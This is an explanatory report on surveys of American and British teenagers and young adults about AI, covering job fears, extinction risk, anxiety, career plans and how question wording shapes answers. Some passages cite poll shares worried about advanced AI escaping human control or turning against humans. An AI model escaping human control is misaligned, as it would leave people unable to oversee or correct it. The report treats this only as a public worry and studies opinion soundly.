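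*Teens and the AI Future* (2026), a survey of 3,000 American pupils in grades 7 to 12 by the education non-profit Britebound, found that 45% were uncertain how AI would affect jobs and society. Among the rest, mixed views were more common than clear optimism or pessimism.

Young adults have become steadily more negative about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 39% in 2024 and 31% in 2021. Among people over 30, most of the rise had happened by 2023.

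Pew asked teenagers and adults different questions at different times, so these results don't show how much gloomier people become as they grow up. Gallup offers a better comparison because it asked school students and young adults the same question. According to K-12 Dive, 74% of school students thought AI was likely to make learning harder, compared with 83% of young adults. The young adults were gloomier, as expected, but by much less than the two Pew surveys seem to suggest.

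*The AI Paradox* (2026) is a Gallup survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, conducted for the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. The share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Anxiety hardly changed, at 42% compared with 41% in the previous year's survey (Gallup, 2025).

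### Worries in their own words and worries from a list

McClain and colleagues asked teenagers whether AI would be good or bad for society, then asked them to explain why in their own words. Of those who expected harm, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, and a quarter mentioned jobs. About one in ten mentioned misinformation, and about as many called AI a threat or open to misuse.

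Teenagers give a different impression when a pollster names the dangers. In 2024 YouGov polled 1,017 American teenagers for the Center for Youth and AI, an advocacy group. TIME reports that 59% were concerned about misinformation, 58% about deepfakes and 47% about advanced AI escaping human control. The table compares the two polls, with Pew's figures recalculated as shares of all teenagers. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

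| Danger | Pew, in their own words | YouGov, named by the pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, weaker thinking or creativity | 9% | – |
| Job loss | 6–7% | – |
| Misinformation | About 3% | 59% |
| Deepfakes | – | 58% |
| AI as a threat or open to misuse | About 3% | – |
| AI escaping human control | – | 47% |

Pew's figures are better for judging what comes to teenagers' minds first, and YouGov's for judging which dangers they are willing to take seriously. Neither column is a good measure of how many teenagers worry day to day. Pew's figures are too low because they leave out anyone who expected AI to do more good than harm but still worried about fake videos. YouGov's are probably too high because it takes no effort to agree that something alarming is a concern.

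Pew's results have no separate category for loss of control. One girl wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans", which combines loss of control with misuse. Someone sorting the answers would have to decide which she meant, and that decision would affect how common each fear appears.

The teenagers in Survation's survey who were worried about AI most often cited jobs (46%) and human creativity (45%), much like those in Pew's. But fewer than three in ten of the teenagers Survation surveyed were worried, so each figure represents only about 13% of the full sample.

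Wording affects answers even on one topic within one survey. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would make learning more difficult. That question describes AI as a shortcut before asking whether it does any damage. When Gallup asked whether AI would help or hurt people's ability to think carefully about information, 42% said it would hurt.

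### Extinction as a priority and as a prediction

In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll. A random sample of that many students has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap. Harvard students may have been more sceptical than the public, or the students who answered may have differed from their classmates.

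No one seems to have surveyed Harvard undergraduates in general on this statement since. The survey at the Harvard book talk included too few of them to show whether student opinion has changed.

Students can also agree with the statement without expecting extinction. A student who puts the chance at 1% could agree because so many lives are at stake, while another who puts it at 20% could disagree because she thinks governments would only make things worse.

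In a survey of elite Chinese students published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, misaligned AI came last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This doesn't necessarily put them at odds with the Harvard students. People can agree with the Harvard statement, which supports action on AI without placing it above other risks, and still rank AI last.

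Polls of adults show more clearly how much question format matters. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to write down the three likeliest causes of human extinction by 2100, and only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. An earlier YouGov poll found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but more were concerned about each of several specific causes, including AI. That makes little sense, since anyone who worries about AI ending humanity should also worry about humanity ending. Naming a cause evidently makes the danger easier to imagine.

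Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may not treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 American voters. In it, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, close to the 6% among all voters.

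Some respondents may have answered casually, and others may think that no politician could help. Whatever the reason, persuading pupils at school that extinction is likely would not necessarily make them care more about AI policy, let alone choose a career in it.

### Fear for jobs

Pollsters ask about job loss more than any other danger from AI. In McClain and Park's survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to leave the US with fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. The table compares this with results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May poll by YouGov (2026) and the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* from autumn 2025.

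| What the question was about | Age | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of US jobs over 20 years | 18–29 | 73% expect fewer | McClain and Park |
| AI's effect on employment over ten years | 18–29 | 69% expect a negative effect | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Jobs that they or their families rely on | Under 30 | 60% worry that AI will replace them | YouGov |
| Their own job prospects | 18–29 | 59% see a threat | Harvard Institute of Politics |
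| Losing their own job or some of their hours | 18–29 | 29% worried | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The figures fall as the question gets closer to the respondent's own life. The last drop is partly because 13% of Annenberg's young adults were not working, but even among those with jobs, only a third were worried. A student can also feel secure in her weekend café job while fearing that nobody will hire her as an accountant.

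The Harvard figure includes people who saw only a minor threat. According to Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?*, 26% of the 2,040 respondents called AI a major threat and 33% a minor one. More people saw a threat from AI than from outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%). SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions* reports that 44% expected AI to reduce opportunities, while 14% expected it to increase them.

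Young people elsewhere have similar fears. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, reports that the European Commission found the same concern about jobs among younger workers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) polled 1,000 British university students in April 2026 and found that 63% thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Among the students, 34% expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public.

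Some 43% of the same students thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 24% of all adults. A student can expect AI to cure diseases and also to take the job she is training for, so a single "optimism" score would leave out much of what these students believe.

Their answers also suggest that people readily accept the forecast a pollster puts to them. When King's College London gave students a choice of answers, 55% said AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created. But 50% thought it likely that, within five years, AI would create nearly twice as many jobs as it destroyed, so at least 5% gave both answers. Some of them probably had no settled view, though they could have meant that jobs would grow at first and collapse later.

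Beliefs about jobs that AI has already taken need similar care. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research points to a smaller share of actual losses, but the two could both be right, because many people can know the same unemployed person. Suppose everyone knows 100 others well enough to hear why they lost a job. If AI had replaced just one person in 320, the chance of knowing at least one of them would be

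1 − (319/320)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 27%.

This assumes respondents know why the employer let someone go. They may blame AI for a redundancy that had another cause, or not hear about one that AI caused.

### School, family and use of the tools

Teenagers hear about the risks of AI at home as well as at school. Gallup found that 59% of school students had talked to their parents about AI. Of those, 83% had discussed how AI might affect the world and 79% the risk of relying on it too much, so about half of all students had discussed each topic with their parents. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 30% of teenagers remembered a teacher discussing how to use AI safely, though the two surveys' questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

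In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), a similar share of American parents of teenagers (54%) said they talked with their child about using chatbots. None of these results show who influenced whom, and teenagers who have read about AI may be making their parents worry.

Frequent AI users feel much better about it than people who never use it. In Gallup's survey, 28% of daily users were anxious about AI and 18% were angry, compared with 60% and 59% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it may also avoid it. Changes in use can't explain why feelings worsened from 2025 to 2026, because use stayed about the same. Excitement fell by 18 points even among daily users.

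Teenagers' confidence about AI is linked to their schooling. Britebound classed fewer than one in four teenagers as "high AI-ready", based on how they rated their own skills, confidence and preparation for work. Teenagers whose teachers encouraged AI use were over six times as likely to be in this group as those whose teachers banned it. But 56% of private school pupils were in the group, compared with 19% of public school pupils, and private school pupils were also far more likely to report encouragement. Family money could therefore explain some of the link, and Britebound warns that its survey can't establish causes.

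The same survey found that teenagers who used AI in more structured ways tended to have more mixed expectations, rather than more optimistic ones. A good course might produce this result, but teenagers who had already thought carefully about AI may also have sought out more structured ways to use it.

The effect of social media is harder to assess. Neither Gallup nor McClain and colleagues report whether teenagers who watch videos about AI catastrophe worry more about it, so we can only guess at the influence of the campaigns that reach millions of viewers.

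No study seems to have linked an ordinary school lesson on AI to pupils' beliefs months or years later. The classroom trials tested pupils at the end of a course or within days of it. A study with a longer follow-up would need a comparison group. Without one, a school could blame its course for the fall in excitement that Gallup found across the whole age group.

### Career plans

Nearly two-thirds of the teenagers in the 2024 YouGov poll said they considered the implications of AI when planning their careers. The figure doesn't show whether or how this changed their plans. It could include teenagers who gave up on programming because AI writes code, others who chose programming to work with AI, and others who want to become nurses because patients will still need human care.

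In Gallup's survey, 48% of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI in their future job, and 52% thought they would need to for further study. This expectation is weak evidence of which subject they will pick, because they could add an AI course to almost any degree.

Some parents try to influence their children's career choices because of AI. King's College London surveyed 729 British parents of children aged 11 to 29. Of these, 29% had encouraged a child to consider a career that AI seemed less likely to replace or affect, and 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it. In addition, 31% had talked to a child about AI and careers, and 30% had encouraged one to learn AI tools. The survey didn't establish whether the children followed this advice.

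A student who fears that AI will take their job might leave computing for a trade, while one who fears loss of control over AI might enter computing to help solve the problem. In the 2024 Harvard survey, half the students worried about their job prospects and 40% wanted extinction risk to be a global priority, but supporting that priority does not necessarily mean planning to work on it. More than half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on AI's future impacts. Such classes could appeal to both kinds of student, so enrolment would not show which concern motivated them.

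The clearest examples of students who changed their plans to reduce AI risk come from selective programmes. One Non-Trivial fellow, for example, moved from cybersecurity and finance towards AI safety. These examples don't show how often students who never applied to such a programme make a similar change.

### Stated plans and enrolment

Enrolment figures are a useful check on whether students followed the plans they reported in polls, but only if the figures cover the year those students would enrol. A 15-year-old polled in 2024 would normally start university around 2027, so enrolment figures from 2025 or 2026 reflect the choices of older students and can't show whether she followed her plan.

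Totals can also hide opposing changes. If 20 students avoid computer science because they fear for programmers' jobs, and 20 others choose it because they want to make AI safer, the total stays the same even though AI changed 40 decisions.

New degrees also make enrollment trends harder to interpret. Suppose a university has 200 new computer science students one year and 180 the next, when it also opens an AI degree with 30 students. Computer science has shrunk by 10%, but the two subjects together have grown by 5%. A report that gave only the first figure would wrongly suggest that fewer students were entering the field.

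University dropout figures don't show why students leave. A student who drops out to join an AI safety organisation, one who thinks AI has made her degree worthless, and one who ran out of money would look identical in the records. Polls can mislead too. In Survation's survey, 35% of British teenagers said university was not worth the cost. Tuition fees are as plausible a reason for that answer as AI, since the reported question was about cost.

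To separate these motives, researchers would have to ask the same students about their beliefs and plans at school, and again after they chose a degree. It would also help to ask what they had considered and rejected. A student who says "I gave up on graphic design because of AI" gives better evidence than one who says only that AI influenced her.

### Anxiety

In Gallup's survey, 42% agreed that AI makes them anxious. This anxiety is self-reported, not medically measured, and could range from slight unease when a teacher mentions chatbots to lying awake at night. The figure also doesn't show whether students fear for their jobs, their ability to write or the human race.

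Teenagers often worry more about other things than about AI. When Survation asked teenagers what made them most anxious, exams and grades came first, at 37%, and 77% felt positive about their own future. Teenagers can be uneasy about AI without that unease dominating their lives, and a lesson that assumes the whole class is frightened may be wrong about most of them.

Anger may deserve more attention than it gets, since it rose while anxiety stayed flat. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that poorer prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger. That is plausible for 22-year-olds looking for a first job, but less so for 14-year-olds. To test this, Gallup would need to compare how anger changed among job-seekers and schoolchildren.

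Nobody seems to have tested whether giving students something to do about AI risk makes them less anxious. Gallup recommends structured practice that builds real competence, which could help a student who fears being unemployable. Getting better at using a chatbot would do much less for a student who fears that people will lose control of AI. That student might feel better after writing to a politician or learning how researchers test AI systems, or might conclude that adults have no solution either.

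A fair trial would give two groups the same lesson on loss of control and add a practical task for only one. Researchers would also have to check what both groups understood. Students given the task might become calmer because they had found a useful way to help, or because the task had wrongly persuaded them that someone had already solved the problem.
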